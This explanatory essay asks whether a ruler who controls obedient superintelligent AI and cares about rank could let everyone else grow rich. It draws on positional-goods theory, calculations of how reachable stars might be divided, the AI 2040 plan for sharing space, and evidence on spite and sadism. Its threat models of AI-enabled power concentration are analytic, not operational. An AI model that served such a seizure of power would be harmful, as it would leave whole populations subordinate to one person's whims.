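# Whether rulers who care only about rank could let everyone else become enormously rich

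## The question: staying on top while everyone else gets richer

Advanced artificial intelligence might one day leave one person, or a small group, in secure control of most of the world's resources. Some of the people who worry about this also expect the technology to make the world far richer. People often care how they compare with others as well as how much they have, and those who reach the very top may care about rank a good deal. If a ruler wanted above all to stay ahead, could everyone else still become enormously richer? The ruler might keep the largest share and let others have the rest, since a billionaire is still ahead of a millionaire. But the ruler might also enjoy being first less if other people were comfortable.

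### A ruler who needs nobody

The ruler in this scenario commands obedient AI systems, which carry out the wishes of whoever controls them and do not act on moral judgements of their own. Such systems could do the work for which rulers have always needed people. *What projects today could most improve a post-AGI world?*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that human labour soon becomes worthless after the arrival of AGI (artificial general intelligence, AI that can do more or less any mental work a person can). Whoever can spend the most on computing can then use more intelligence than anyone else. On this account, a single person could in principle control the armed forces and the whole economy.

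*Extreme power concentration*, an overview from the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, argues that governments today have selfish reasons to look after their people, because healthy, contented people work better, pay more tax and are less likely to rebel. If machines do the work and generate the government's revenue, those reasons disappear. Strikes have little effect when nobody needs the strikers, and an uprising stands little chance against an automated army. Even the ruler's death might change nothing, because a government of AI systems could go on serving the ruler's values indefinitely.

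The resources at stake may also extend far beyond Earth, to the matter and energy of all the stars and galaxies that a spacefaring civilization could reach. 80,000 Hours describes how the leader in AI could be the first to develop advanced space technology, claim these cosmic resources, and keep them for good if such claims turn out to be easy to defend. It is unclear whether being first would bring any such advantage, as 80,000 Hours acknowledges, but this possibility explains why people who discuss the subject talk about dividing up galaxies.

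*Paths to extreme power concentration* (nonplus, November 2026) estimates a chance of about 23% that fewer than 25 people end up controlling the future. The estimate assumes that superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human, arrives this century and that its makers solve the alignment problem, so that AI systems reliably do what the people controlling them intend. Most of the risk involves a head of government. The two largest routes are an autocracy that overtakes the democracies in AI and an elected leader who teams up with a leading AI company. Routes that involve only a company's leader add up to about 8%. These numbers are one careful writer's judgement rather than measurements. They combine gut estimates with a simple model whose inputs are also gut estimates, and nonplus gives them wide ranges.

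A ruler this secure has lost the ordinary reasons for treating subjects well or badly. 80,000 Hours points out that autocrats repress people partly to hold on to power, and a ruler who could never lose power would not have that reason to torture dissidents. The ruler might still act out of spite, fanatical ideology or generosity. AI might produce enough wealth for most people to live better than the richest do today, if those in power "chose to allow it". The subjects' lives would then depend on what the ruler wanted.

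### Positional desires and positional goods

A ruler might want to stand above other people. This is a positional desire, meaning one that depends on a person's place relative to others, however much the person has. Wanting the largest house on the street is positional, while wanting a warm house is not.

Most of the vocabulary for this subject goes back to the economist Fred Hirsch, who coined the term "positional goods" in *Social Limits to Growth* (1976). Hirsch wanted to explain why economic growth kept its appeal even though its results so often disappointed people. Part of his answer was that growth increases the supply of only some goods. Food and clothing belong to what he called the material economy, where better technology yields more from each hour of work with no loss of quality. Old Master paintings, unspoilt landscapes and leadership jobs belong to the positional economy, where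 higher productivity does not increase the supply. Once people have enough to eat and wear, they turn to these positional goods and spend more and more effort competing for them.

Hirsch never gave a short definition of positional goods, and later writers have used the term for different things. In *What is a positional good?*, Tyssedal (2025) reconstructs the concept from Hirsch's book. On this reading, positional goods are scarce goods whose supply can't increase much, if at all, without a drop in quality, at least in the short or medium term. The limit can be physical, as with the painting, or social. A holiday spot is no longer undiscovered once enough tourists have found it, and a status symbol no longer confers status when everybody owns one.

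Such goods are "positional" because access to them depends on a person's position in the distribution of something else, usually money. If two houses come up for sale in an attractive neighbourhood, they go to the two buyers willing and able to pay the most. If everyone's income doubled, the same two buyers would probably get them at a higher price. So a person with no interest in status may still need to stay ahead of other people to get things that exist in small numbers.

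The economist Robert Frank uses Hirsch's term in a different sense, which is now the common one in economics and the social sciences. For Frank, a good is positional if its value depends relatively heavily on how it compares with other goods of the same kind. Houses are positional in this sense even though builders can always put up more of them, whereas the seashore is positional in Hirsch's sense even though people love it for the sea and not for how it compares with what others have. Philosophers mostly follow a related definition from Harry Brighouse and Adam Swift (2006), for whom a good is positional if its value to its owner depends on the owner's place in the distribution of that good.

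In *A Losing Game*, Drissen illustrates the comparative idea with a passage from Karl Marx. A small house satisfies its occupant as long as the neighbouring houses are just as small, but when a palace goes up next door, the house seems to shrink to a hut, though nobody has touched it. The passage is a warning about subjects as well as rulers, since people with far more than their grandparents had may still feel cramped next to a palace. Not every comparison concerns standing, however. In Tyssedal's example, a pair of headphones sounds worse once its owner has tried a better pair, regardless of how the owner ranks among other headphone owners.

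How rich an all-powerful ruler's subjects can become depends heavily on whether the ruler wants goods in fixed supply or goods valued for being better than other people's. A ruler who wants the original Rembrandts and the best stretch of coast can take them and still let subjects become as rich as they like in everything that factories can multiply. Technology might even loosen some of the limits, because a fixed supply matters only while good substitutes are lacking, and a civilization able to build new coastlines would have substitutes for many things that are scarce today. But a ruler who values a palace for being grander than other people's palaces enjoys it less each time a subject builds one, even though the ruler's own palace is unchanged.

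The top place in any ranking fits both senses, because its value comes from comparison and its supply is fixed. No technology will ever let everyone have it. Frank observed that arithmetic fixes the number of highest places, and Hirsch counted the satisfaction of being above others among his socially scarce goods.

Hirsch called competition for positional goods a zero-sum game, in which "what winners win, losers lose". That is true of rank itself, since nobody can move up an ordering without someone else moving down. But wealth need not be zero-sum, even among people who care about rank. Drissen objects to a related confusion among philosophers, who kept calling the competition zero-sum after they had changed the meaning of "positional goods". Drissen prefers to speak of win-lose contests, in which one party can gain only if another loses but the two amounts need not match. A subject who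 moves from a hut to a palace, for example, may gain far more than the ruler loses by seeing it. But the ruler decides whether the subject may move, and may refuse because of that smaller loss.

A society can also have more than one status hierarchy. Vlad Tarko, in an abstract that appears in Marginal Revolution's *Polycentric Status Contests*, grants that contests for position become more prominent as societies grow richer, but his model predicts that markets tend to split the worst of these contests into competing hierarchies, whereas governments often support a single one. A secure ruler might be content to lead one hierarchy and leave the others alone, or might insist that there be only one.

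### What the ruler might compare

"Staying on top" is ambiguous even when everyone agrees that what matters is how the ruler compares with others. In a world of two people, for example, the ruler might own 90 ships and the only subject 10.

- *Ordinal rank* is place in an ordering, so the ruler is first and the subject second, exactly as they would be with 51 ships and 49.
- *Share* is the fraction of all resources that a person holds, which for the ruler is nine tenths.
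- *Ratio* is the ruler's holdings divided by the subject's, so the ruler has nine ships for every one of the subject's.
- *Gap* is the ruler's holdings minus the subject's, which here comes to 80 ships.

If the fleet grows tenfold and the ruler keeps the same share, the ruler has 900 ships and the subject has 100. The subject has made a large absolute gain, meaning an improvement in what a person has or can do, measured without comparison to anyone else. The ruler's rank, share and ratio are unchanged, and the gap has widened. If only the subject's fleet had grown, from 10 ships to 80, the ruler would still be first but would have lost ground on share, ratio and gap. A ruler who cares only about rank might not even notice that change, while one who cares about the other measures would find it intolerable.

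A ruler's reference group, the people they compare themselves with, might be the other members of a small ruling circle or the great conquerors of the past, rather than the ruler's own subjects.

### Can, would, and could be relied on

Arguments about rank-minded rulers tend to mix up three questions. The simplest, which arithmetic can settle, is whether a ruler can hold a very high rank while the subjects are very rich. In Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*, Scott Alexander suggests that the world after a technological explosion may be so rich that a tiny amount of redistribution, together with private charity, would let even the poor live like kings, though he also points readers to a strong objection. A few immortal trillionaires could still control most of the cosmic resources.

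Whether a ruler who cares about rank would let everyone else become rich is a question about psychology. A ruler who could make subjects rich without losing rank might still decline, out of indifference or out of spite, meaning a willingness to give something up to make someone else worse off. Evidence about how people behave when they can help or harm those below them is therefore relevant. The size of the galaxy matters only because it lets a ruler be generous while giving up little.

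A ruler who let others grow rich might also later change course. 80,000 Hours argues that people in secure power would be strongly tempted to go back on good intentions whenever other people's interests became inconvenient, and would face no repercussions for doing so. Subjects could therefore be rich one year with the ruler's permission and have no reason to expect to be rich the next. Showing that rank and shared abundance are compatible doesn't establish that a ruler would choose both, or that subjects could rely on that choice lasting.

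### Poor, excluded or powerless

Subjects could lose out through poverty, exclusion or subordination. Poor people lack the means to live well. Exclusion means barring people from particular goods, whatever else they have. A subject with a hundred houses could be excluded from a coast that the ruler closes to all outsiders, without being poor in any ordinary sense. Subordination means keeping people unable to influence, resist or escape the ruler's decisions, even if they are very rich.

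Rose Hadshar, a researcher at Forethought, described in an interview with 80,000 Hours how people might be both comfortable and subordinate. In her scenario, Americans still vote, and the candidate who offers the most appealing handouts wins. People accept this because they are getting rich. Behind the scenes, a small group of oligarchs decides foreign policy and investment, and shapes people's information and ideologies. Alexander quotes a gentler picture from another blog, No Set Gauge, whose best case is a kind of Norway, much richer than the real one but more unequal and almost completely static, with AI in place of oil. Nobody goes hungry in either society. Both could satisfy someone who cares only about absolute gains in wealth, but not someone who cares about self-government.

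These distinctions have led to three positions. One is that a ruler gives up almost nothing to keep rank, because a fixed share of a vast and growing total can keep the ruler far ahead while every subject becomes rich. Another is that enjoying rank means keeping others down, because a rank-minded ruler enjoys other people's lower condition, which general abundance would take away. The third is that subjects could be rich but not powerful, because a ruler can share wealth and stay on top, but sharing power, a positional good, means giving some of it up.

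## The case that rank costs almost nothing to keep

People who think a ruler could stay on top without holding anyone back usually start with the cost of generosity. A landowner who lived off the labour of serfs could not free them without losing most of his own income. A ruler with obedient AI doesn't need his subjects' labour, and could make them all richer than any king in history with a single order, without noticing the expense.

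A ruler could give that order without being unusually generous. Most people care a little about strangers and give something to charity during their lives. They usually give only a little because they also need money for things like rent and their children's school shoes. Someone who owns galaxies has almost no competing needs, so the same slight concern could lead them to give a great deal.

### What secure power might do to a person

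The optimists also expect the ruler to become kinder with time. They think past rulers did most of their harm out of fear, greed or ignorance. A king who lost his throne might well be killed, and his advisers had every reason to flatter him. A ruler with a loyal superintelligence would be safe, lack nothing and be able to get an honest answer to any question. The ruler would also have centuries to think, and would probably be curious enough to ask the AI whether critics who called them a tyrant and a buffoon had a point. The optimists add that most people would rather spend eternity as a great hero than a great villain if both were equally easy.

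A ruler could order the AI to be more tactful. The optimists reply that the ruler would remember giving that order, whereas people ordinarily deceive themselves without noticing. They admit that the contest for power favours ruthless people and makes them worse, but they expect security to undo much of that damage. Nobody has ever held power this secure, so we can't settle from history whether it would.

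A taste for status fits fairly easily into this picture. Suppose the ruler wants statues, a weekly holiday in his honour and a big festival every summer. Subjects might find this silly, but they could put up with it for a thousand years if the rest of their lives were excellent. The taste may also fade. The ruler learns nothing about what people really think from praise they have to give, and after two centuries of it most rulers would probably want something else.

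The pleasure of owning more than everyone else may not fade in the same way, because it doesn't depend on anyone's sincerity. But a ruler who only wants to own the most can do so even if his subjects are rich. The optimists also point out that powerful people mostly compete with their rivals and seldom bother to torment ordinary people. A ruler who compares himself with other rulers has no particular reason to mind what his subjects own.

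In the most detailed version of this case, the estimated chance of good to very good outcomes is 90–99% if one powerful person gains control of superintelligence and keeps it for as long as they like. The estimated chance of very bad outcomes is 1–10%, mainly because the person might be a sadist or a psychopath whom no amount of safety or information would improve. These estimates are guesses from general psychology, and their author acknowledges that the evidence is indirect and the uncertainty large.

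A future counts as good in these estimates if, roughly, both the people living in it and thoughtful people today would approve of it. A future in which the ruler keeps most of the galaxies for private projects can therefore count as good. The estimates are for the kind of person likely to gain control of advanced AI, whatever that person wants. The odds should be somewhat worse for the subjects of a ruler who wants above all to stand higher than others. Even the 1–10% is alarming when the outcome might last forever.

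### How many generous people it takes

Scott Alexander makes the point more lightly in the Astral Codex Ten post *You Have Only X Years To Escape Permanent Moon Ownership*. He is writing for well-off people in Silicon Valley who fear that anyone who isn't an oligarch when AI takes over the economy will belong to a "permanent underclass". Alexander thinks that futures in which a few oligarchs capture everything are rare compared with those in which everyone dies or everyone has plenty. He argues that his readers would be fine even in the oligarchs' futures, because Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, has pledged to give 10% of his wealth to the less fortunate. The worst case, he concludes, is owning a terraformed moon in one of Amodei's galaxies.

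A pledge like this reassures people only as far as they can trust it, and no court could hold an all-powerful ruler to one. But Alexander also argues in his essay that if people spread across millions of galaxies, an enormous number of future historians will study the few people who were alive at the start. A woman who lent Jesus a cloth on the way to the crucifixion became St Veronica, with a feast day and countless paintings, while the richest olive merchant in Jerusalem that year is long forgotten. Alexander doesn't apply this idea to rulers, but a ruler who wanted to be admired by future generations might achieve that better by giving galaxies away than by keeping them.

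*Would concentration of power be bad, given offense-dominant weapons?* reaches a similar conclusion from a grimmer starting point. Advanced AI might make it cheap to build weapons that no defence works against. The only protection would then be to stop those weapons from spreading, so a few governments, probably those of the United States and China, would have to keep the most dangerous AI to themselves, leaving everyone else at their mercy.

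The author thinks most people would probably still be all right, because giving everyone an extraordinarily good life would cost a tiny fraction of what such an economy produces. An AI that cared nothing for people would not spend even that, but most humans have some wish to help others. If a handful of politicians and executives controlled almost all labour, a few of them could pay for everybody.

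The author argues that generous rulers with comparable weapons could keep the selfish ones from pushing them aside. The United States is far stronger than North Korea but doesn't try to overthrow its government, because North Korea could do terrible damage with nuclear weapons before it lost. A generous ruler could likewise threaten to retaliate if the others moved against the public, and superintelligent systems might make such threats reliable.

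This protection depends on there being several rulers. Suppose each potential ruler has a 30% chance of being generous enough. If those chances are independent, a group of ten has a 97% chance of including at least one who is. With a single ruler the chance is 30%, and nobody can threaten retaliation if that ruler turns out to be selfish. Real rulers would have more in common than ten strangers, so the group's chance would be lower than 97%. A ruler who disliked seeing subjects prosper could also threaten generous colleagues. One reader of the essay replied that many people's urge to lord it over others is much stronger than their urge to help.

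The essay does not treat inequality as bad in itself. Elon Musk could afford to send his children to university for millions of years, but this takes nothing away from the author's four years on a scholarship. The example works well for what a student learns, but less well for the advantage a degree gives over other job applicants, which is a positional good in Brighouse and Swift's sense. That advantage would matter less where nobody needs a job.

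Generosity might not have to come from the people in charge. *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI* describes a scenario in which only the United States gets rich from AI and its government does nothing for anyone abroad. With extreme enough growth, the minority of wealthy Americans who care about foreigners might still be able to end material poverty.

### Two sextillion stars among ten billion people

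How rich the subjects would be with a small share depends on how much there is to share. *If the stars were given out today* uses an estimate from *The Edges of Our Universe*, a paper by the philosopher Toby Ord, that people could ever affect about 20 billion galaxies. At 100 billion stars per galaxy, a common estimate, that makes two sextillion (2 × 10²¹) stars.

Suppose the ruler keeps 99.99% of the stars and 10 billion subjects divide the rest equally. The remaining 0.01% is 2 × 10¹⁷ stars, or 20 million for each subject.

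The general rule is simple. If *N* is the total, *s* the ruler's share and *P* the number of subjects, then each subject has

(1 − *s*) × *N* / *P*.

As long as *s* and *P* stay the same, a subject's holdings grow in proportion to the total, as they did with the 90 ships and the 10.

The rule also shows how little the ruler would have to give up to make everyone else much richer. If the ruler's share falls from 99.99% to 99.9%, each subject's share grows tenfold to 200 million stars, and the ruler loses less than a tenth of one per cent. If the ruler gives away a tenth of everything, as Amodei has pledged to do with his wealth, each subject gets about 20 billion stars, so Alexander's moon was a very cautious guess. A ruler who kept only half would still own ten billion galaxies, and every subject would own the equivalent of one.

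A fixed share could come about without anyone decreeing it. On Astral Codex Ten, Alexander summarizes an argument from the blog No Set Gauge. Once AI does all the work, nobody can get ahead by working or founding a company. Everyone has equally good AI investment advice and so earns about the same return. Everyone's wealth then grows at the same rate, so each person keeps the share they started with.

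*If the stars were given out today* estimates what people would get if the starting shares matched today's distribution of wealth. The poorest 40%, those with less than $10,000, would get an average of about three billion stars each, some 3% of the Milky Way. Those with more than $50 billion would get around five million Milky Ways each. So a ruler who kept 99.99% would leave a typical subject with less than a hundredth of what a poor person would get if today's distribution carried over into space.

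The generous-looking result also depends on people reaching other galaxies. In the table, the subjects' share stays at 0.01% and the population at 10 billion, and only the total to be divided changes.

| What people can use | Each subject's part if the ruler keeps 99.99% | Each person's part if everyone shares equally |
|---|---|---|
| Sunlight that reaches the Earth | 1.7 kilowatts | 17 megawatts |
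| The Sun's whole output | 3.8 terawatts | 38,000 terawatts |
| The Milky Way | a thousandth of a star | 10 stars |
| All reachable galaxies | 20 million stars | 200 billion stars |

An average person today uses between two and three kilowatts, counting industry and transport, and the whole world uses about 20 terawatts. A ruler who took 99.99% of the sunlight reaching Earth would therefore leave the subjects with less energy than people use now. If the ruler took the same share of the Sun's whole output, each subject would have about a fifth of the energy that all of humanity uses today. Energy is only a rough stand-in for wealth, because better technology gets more out of each kilowatt, but the difference between those two rows is so large that the roughness hardly matters. The subjects could become enormously rich without other galaxies, but they would need an economy that has outgrown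 the Earth.

The period before that looks similar when measured in money. *If the stars were given out today* puts the world's wealth in 2022 at about $450 trillion, using a figure from the bank UBS. If a ruler seized 99.99% of that and left the rest to 10 billion people, each would have $4.50. The economy would have to grow ten-thousandfold before they had $45,000 each, which is what they would get if today's wealth were divided equally. A ruler who wanted to spare people those years of misery could leave them what they have and take only the growth. That would be much kinder, but they would get no richer until the ruler's share reached 99.99%, after which their fixed share would grow with the economy.

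Population growth would also dilute the subjects' wealth. If their numbers grew by about 1% a year, they would double every 70 years. After 24 doublings, or less than 1,700 years, 20 million stars a head would have shrunk to little more than one. The same would happen under an equal division, only later. So a fixed share would keep the subjects rich only if they or the ruler limited population growth.

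### How *AI 2040* shares out space

Some people who want to prevent a dictatorship have also accepted very unequal shares of space. Thomas Larsen, Daniel Kokotajlo and four colleagues published the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* in July 2026. They wrote it partly because a careless race to superintelligence might leave a tiny group, or a single person, in control of the world's only army of superintelligences. It describes a future they recommend, not one they predict. In the scenario, the United States and China agree in 2029 not to race each other, and nobody builds superintelligence until 2040.

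The people in this scenario get rich well before anyone divides up a galaxy. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, every American receives a "citizen's dividend" that rises from $25,000 a year in 2033 to $1.6 million in 2035, after adjusting for a steep fall in prices. The AI Futures Project has the average person's real wealth growing about 200-fold over the 2030s. At that pace, the ten-thousandfold increase that the stingy ruler's subjects have to wait for would take about 17 years.

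Alexander, who helped with some of the writing, explains that the team kept space out of the main text because they worried that discussing which kind of auction should divide the galaxies would put off policymakers in Washington. The plan for dividing them appears in an epilogue and a supplement instead. Each person receives tickets worth, on average, a ten-billionth of everything people could ever reach, as one reader puts it in the comments on *AI 2040*. By the count of stars above, that share is two galaxies.

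People may sell their tickets, however, and the rich can offer them houses, money and other things on Earth in return. This happens in the epilogue, so permanent ownership of the cosmos reflects the distribution of wealth from before advanced AI. The plan also reserves 10% of the resources for people who behaved altruistically. The resulting underclass is rich by the standards of 2026 but permanently far behind, which the epilogue presents as a tolerable flaw in an otherwise wonderful future.

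Slavery and torture would be banned everywhere, whoever owns the place. The supplement suggests that every probe sent to another star should carry a guardian superintelligence to protect property, an idea that Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) develops further. Others doubt that today's property rights would survive superintelligence at all, as in the discussion of *On Owning Galaxies*.

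The same reader points out that the scheme would flood the market with an enormous amount of property, and doubts there is enough money on Earth to persuade more than a small minority of people to sell their galaxies, even if they don't care much about them. If the reader is right, the final distribution would be considerably more equal than the one in the epilogue.

People in *AI 2040* start with equal tickets and decide what to do with them, while subjects of an all-powerful ruler would start with whatever the ruler left them. The two arrangements could still end with similar holdings, so the same complaint about what a small share is worth applies to both.

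### If every star buys more years

A critic of the *AI 2040* epilogue argues that cosmic inequality would affect how long people live, not just what luxuries they have. Any living or thinking thing needs usable energy, and a civilization that had cured disease and ageing would eventually be limited by how much of it was left. A thousand galaxies hold about a thousand times as much as one. A mansion adds less and less to a person's life as it gets bigger, but extra years may not lose their value like that. On this view, someone who ends up with one galaxy in a world where others have a thousand must die about a thousand times sooner, because of how wealth happened to be distributed in the decade when AGI arrived.

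The critic also doubts that being rich by our standards would mean having no serious problems. People in rich countries today are far better off than anyone was 500 years ago, and famine and plague rarely kill them. But some still die because they can't afford medicine or have nowhere to live. People noticed new kinds of hardship once the old ones had gone, and the same may happen again.

Accepting the permanent gap in advance could also do harm now. If people expect everyone to keep whatever they hold when AGI arrives, they have a strong reason to take reckless risks to get rich first and to oppose any safety measure that might delay their gains.

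The critic proposes two remedies, neither of which takes anything from the rich. One is to bar people from selling their shares of space, borrowing against them or leasing them out for a thousand years. American law already stops people from selling their organs or signing away their Social Security benefits. Letting people sell went badly in Russia, where the state gave citizens vouchers for shares in its companies after the Soviet Union collapsed. Many sold them cheaply, and within a decade a few people controlled most of the wealth. The supplement to *AI 2040* considers making people wait before they can sell, though it calls even this somewhat paternalistic.

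The other remedy is to leave most of space unallocated for now. People might divide up everything within 1,000 light-years today, then decide later, by some contest or civic process, who gets the next 1,000, and so on outwards. A similar schedule in the supplement hands out a tenth of the resources now, a tenth in a century and a tenth in a millennium. A reader objected that people could win the later rounds by making copies of themselves, and the critic suggested counting a person and all their copies as one claimant.

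Both remedies were designed for a working legal system. Under an all-powerful ruler, a ban on selling shares would last only as long as the ruler liked, and later rounds would give subjects little if the ruler took 99.99% of each. A ruler who wanted to be generous could still adopt both remedies. The ban on sales would keep subjects from selling their stars to the ruler's friends for a few years of amusement.

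The usual answer to the complaint about lifespans is that the gain over today would still be immense. The Sun will give off about 10⁴⁴ joules before it dies, and an average person today uses about 8 × 10¹⁰ joules a year. If subjects could store starlight without loss, which is a very optimistic assumption, a star like the Sun could support one person at today's rate for roughly 10³³ years. A subject with 20 million such stars could live for roughly 2.5 × 10⁴⁰ years, while the universe is now about 1.4 × 10¹⁰ years old.

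An equal share would last 10,000 times longer still. The same subject is therefore almost unimaginably richer than people today, but has 99.99% less than an equal division would have provided. People who argue about whether keeping rank takes much from everyone else often have different comparisons in mind. Someone who compares the subjects with us will think the ruler astonishingly generous, while someone who believes everyone has an equal claim to the stars will think the ruler has stolen nearly all of the subjects' share. The critic of *AI 2040* accepts both comparisons. The critic would be grateful for that future, which is better than at least 95% of those the critic expects, but objects to anyone calling its inequality acceptable.

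The size of the loss depends on how much extra years are worth. If each additional year is worth as much as the one before, the subject gets only a ten-thousandth of the value of an equal share. But suppose each tenfold increase in lifespan is worth the same, so that going from 100 years to 1,000 is worth as much as going from 1,000 to 10,000. Lengthening a life from 80 years to 2.5 × 10⁴⁰ takes more than 38 such increases, and an equal division would add only four more. The subject then gets about nine tenths of the gain from an equal share.

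Few people have clear intuitions about the difference between a hundred billion years and ten trillion, since both sound like "for ever". Another critic of this kind of inequality grants that, but points out that the difference would feel real to someone whose loved ones were dying at the end of the hundred billion. If twenty people held 99% of the universe and used it mostly for themselves, the rest of civilization could grow to only about 1% of its possible size. Most of the people who might have lived never would, which is also a loss, though no subject would feel it. It matters a great deal to people who think a future with more happy people is better, but hardly at all to those who care only about people who actually exist.

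If extra years of life never lose their value, the ruler can always use another galaxy to live longer. This weakens the argument that generosity takes little sacrifice because nobody can enjoy a billion galaxies alone. Each star given to a subject would shorten the ruler's life by as much as it lengthened the subject's, so the ruler would have a reason to be stingy that has nothing to do with rank. That reason would be weak if the subjects got only 0.01% of the stars. Leaving them that much would shorten the ruler's almost endless life by 0.01%, the equivalent of about three days for someone today with 80 years left. A ruler who refused would probably have some motive other than wanting to live longer.

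## The case that enjoying rank means keeping others down

Vladimir Slepnev, a programmer who writes online as cousin_it, thinks that people who count on a ruler's generosity overlook the pleasure of having other people beneath you. He agrees that most people have some small wish to help strangers, but says powerful people also have a small urge to lord it over others. He expects this urge to do more harm in a very unequal world than charity does good.

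Once the powerful no longer need workers and soldiers, he says, everyone else will depend on their charity. Some people will end up in pleasant zones under a kind ruler, but many others will end up under someone less kind. He ranked five possible futures from best to worst and put the one in which obedient AI serves governments, companies and rich individuals third. It came below an even spread of power and a future in which moral AIs control a good part of the universe, but above one in which AI kills everyone.

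In August 2026 Slepnev published a debate with Seth Herd, who takes the optimistic side. The 90–99% estimate of good outcomes comes from Herd's longer version of his case, *Extreme concentration of power over ASI has non-obvious advantages* (ASI is artificial superintelligence). They exchanged drafts for about ten rounds, each revising to answer the other, and still disagreed at the end. In the debate, Slepnev argues that abuse depends mostly on the size of the power difference. His examples are a head of department, who is more likely to bully a junior clerk than a senior one, and Leopold II of Belgium, who treated the Belgians well and the Congolese horribly.

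### When cruelty is as cheap as kindness

A ruler with an enormous fortune could act on even a slight wish to keep others poor, just as optimists say he could act on a slight wish to make them rich. With one order to an obedient AI, he could do either to ten billion people and barely notice the expense.

People are also much scarcer than stars. A ruler with two different wishes can usually satisfy both by using some stars for each. But there are only about ten billion people, and he can't make the same person both rich and poor, so no number of stars set aside for charity will help anyone he has decided to keep down.

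Herd thinks the outcome is decided by whether a person wishes others well more than he wishes them ill. He calls people who do "basically good" and believes the vast majority are, including most psychopaths. But he adds in a footnote that the desire for power or dominance is largely separate and has complex effects on the outcome. This makes his reply much weaker for a ruler who cares about rank. Such a ruler can be fond of his subjects and still want them to stay below him, as some employers are fond of their servants but want them to remain servants.

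Herd claims that past rulers hurt people mostly out of greed or fear. One commenter replied sharply that ordinary evil works this way. Plenty of people could gain by hurting someone, and the decent ones don't do it. It did not reassure the commenter that rulers would hurt people only for pleasure or profit. Herd answered that profit no longer matters in the future he describes. Abundance may remove the profit, but a ruler who enjoys looking down on people could enjoy it just as much if he owned a billion galaxies.

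A ruler who cares only about rank might enjoy it even more when goods are plentiful, because he would have little else left to want. David Althaus, who researches the dangers of malevolent and fanatical leaders, accepted in an online discussion that zero-sum status games could become more common as scarcity recedes. Many people today are safe and comfortable but still worry about what others think of them. Herd agrees that competition for social standing could outlast competition for goods. He thinks being horrible is a bad way to win most status contests, though it wins some of them with some crowds.

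### What subjects might have to go without

The most obvious way to keep people down is to keep them poor. Suppose a ruler enjoys the contrast between his life and his subjects' lives, and decides that none of them may use more than ten times as much energy as the average person uses today. Most people alive now would be delighted with that much. Ten billion subjects would need about 250 terawatts, or 0.15% of the sunlight that reaches the Earth. But they would never get more, however many galaxies the ruler acquired, and the limit would save him almost no energy.

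A harsher ruler might want to see hunger and shabby clothes. His subjects would then gain nothing from growth, and many would lose what they have. But it isn't clear that a ruler needs others to be poor to enjoy the contrast with them. A palace the size of a city looks grand next to a comfortable suburb, and the ruler could build a bigger one if the suburb improved. A ruler who needs his neighbours to be hungry seems to enjoy their hunger as well as his own rank.

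A ruler could also keep a few goods for himself and let his subjects have nearly everything else. Being denied one luxury would hardly matter to people who could have thousands of others, but places on Earth are harder to replace. If the ruler closed a whole country to everyone else, most people would lose little, but those who had lived there would lose the town where their grandparents are buried. That would be a serious loss even if they had better houses and better weather elsewhere.

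Denying people life extension would be far worse. Even a ruler who kept 99.99% of the reachable stars would leave each of his subjects enough energy for an almost endless life. But if he banned treatments for ageing, they would die at around 80 with nearly all of that energy unused.

If each tenfold increase in lifespan is worth the same, a ruler who keeps 99.99% of the stars deprives each subject of only about a tenth of the possible gain. A ruler who bans life extension deprives them of all of it, even if he gives away every star he owns. His subjects could still have 80 wonderful years without illness or money worries, much better than most people have ever had, but they would miss most of what abundance could offer.

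A ruler who cares about rank may most want to keep goods like this for himself. Few people are impressed by a private beach, but the only person who never died would stand apart from everyone else who ever lived. He would have to watch all his friends die, though, and might start making exceptions for them. He could also let his subjects live for a million years while he lived for a trillion. That would give them about four of the tenfold increases and still leave him the longest-lived person by far. Only a ruler who wanted to be the sole person to escape old age would need the complete ban.

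Mental enhancement is harder to judge. Technology might one day let people improve their memory, intelligence or capacity for enjoyment. Subjects who couldn't use it could still enjoy everything that rich people enjoy now, but they would miss whatever only enhanced minds can appreciate. We can't say how much that is, because our own minds aren't enhanced. Subjects would also struggle to understand the ruler's decisions, let alone resist them.

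Finally, a ruler might enjoy other people's suffering for its own sake. No amount of economic growth would help his victims, and technology could make their situation worse than anything in history, because an AI could keep them alive when they would otherwise have died. Everyone else could still become rich. How bad the outcome was would depend on how many victims he wanted and what he did to them, and even a small number could be a moral catastrophe.

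### Spite, sadism and wanting to be first

The desire to come first doesn't require wanting to hurt people. *What is malevolence?*, an essay on the dark traits that would be dangerous in people who control advanced AI, distinguishes three of the motives for doing so. Sadism is a tendency to enjoy causing or watching other people's suffering. A spiteful person always gives something up to hurt others and may not enjoy it. Vengefulness is a disposition to harm people in return for a perceived wrong. A person can have any of these traits without caring about rank. For example, a sadist might enjoy watching his own boss suffer.

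If a ruler's wealth and his subjects' wealth both doubled, a ruler who wanted only to be first would have no reason to object. A ruler who enjoyed his subjects' poverty would have a reason, and a spiteful one would give up part of his own gain to stop theirs. But a ruler with obedient AI could usually harm people without losing anything himself, so he wouldn't need to be spiteful in this sense. Mildly enjoying their poverty could be enough to make him keep them poor.

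In real people, the dark traits tend to occur together. Some psychologists think a single underlying factor explains much of this overlap, similar to how general intelligence explains much of the correlation between mental abilities. Narcissism, which involves self-importance and entitlement, is probably the dark trait closest to a desire for rank. A very narcissistic ruler is therefore more likely than average to be callous or sadistic.

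People who reach the top may also have more of these traits than other people. *What is malevolence?* cites Sanz-García and colleagues (2021), who combined 16 samples of adults and estimated that 4.5% of the general population are psychopaths, compared with 12.9% of managers, executives and some other professionals. These estimates vary a lot with the test used, and the strictest test gave only 1.2% for the general population. Althaus and Baumann (2020), in *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors*, add that dictators with strongly narcissistic, psychopathic or sadistic traits took part in some of the greatest catastrophes in history.

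Some ordinary people also say they would accept harm to themselves to make others suffer. *What is malevolence?* reports the answers of more than 37,000 people in over 30 countries to a questionnaire about dark traits. Nearly 17% agreed that they would like to make some people suffer even if it meant going to hell with them. About 21% said they would take a punch if someone they disliked got two. These are answers to single questions about imaginary situations, and experiments with real money are a better test of whether people will pay to put others below them. The questions also concern only "some people" or someone the respondent dislikes, so a person could agree with both and still want nearly everyone to be rich.

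Some people want others to suffer as a punishment. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* describes a survey of 1,084 people. In the United States, Britain and Pakistan, 11–14% thought that humanity should create a hell to torment the wicked forever if one doesn't already exist. These respondents also said that at least 1% of humanity, or about 80 million people, deserved this punishment, and chose "forever" when asked separately how long it should last. Some of them may have been joking, though they would have had to give consistent answers to several questions.

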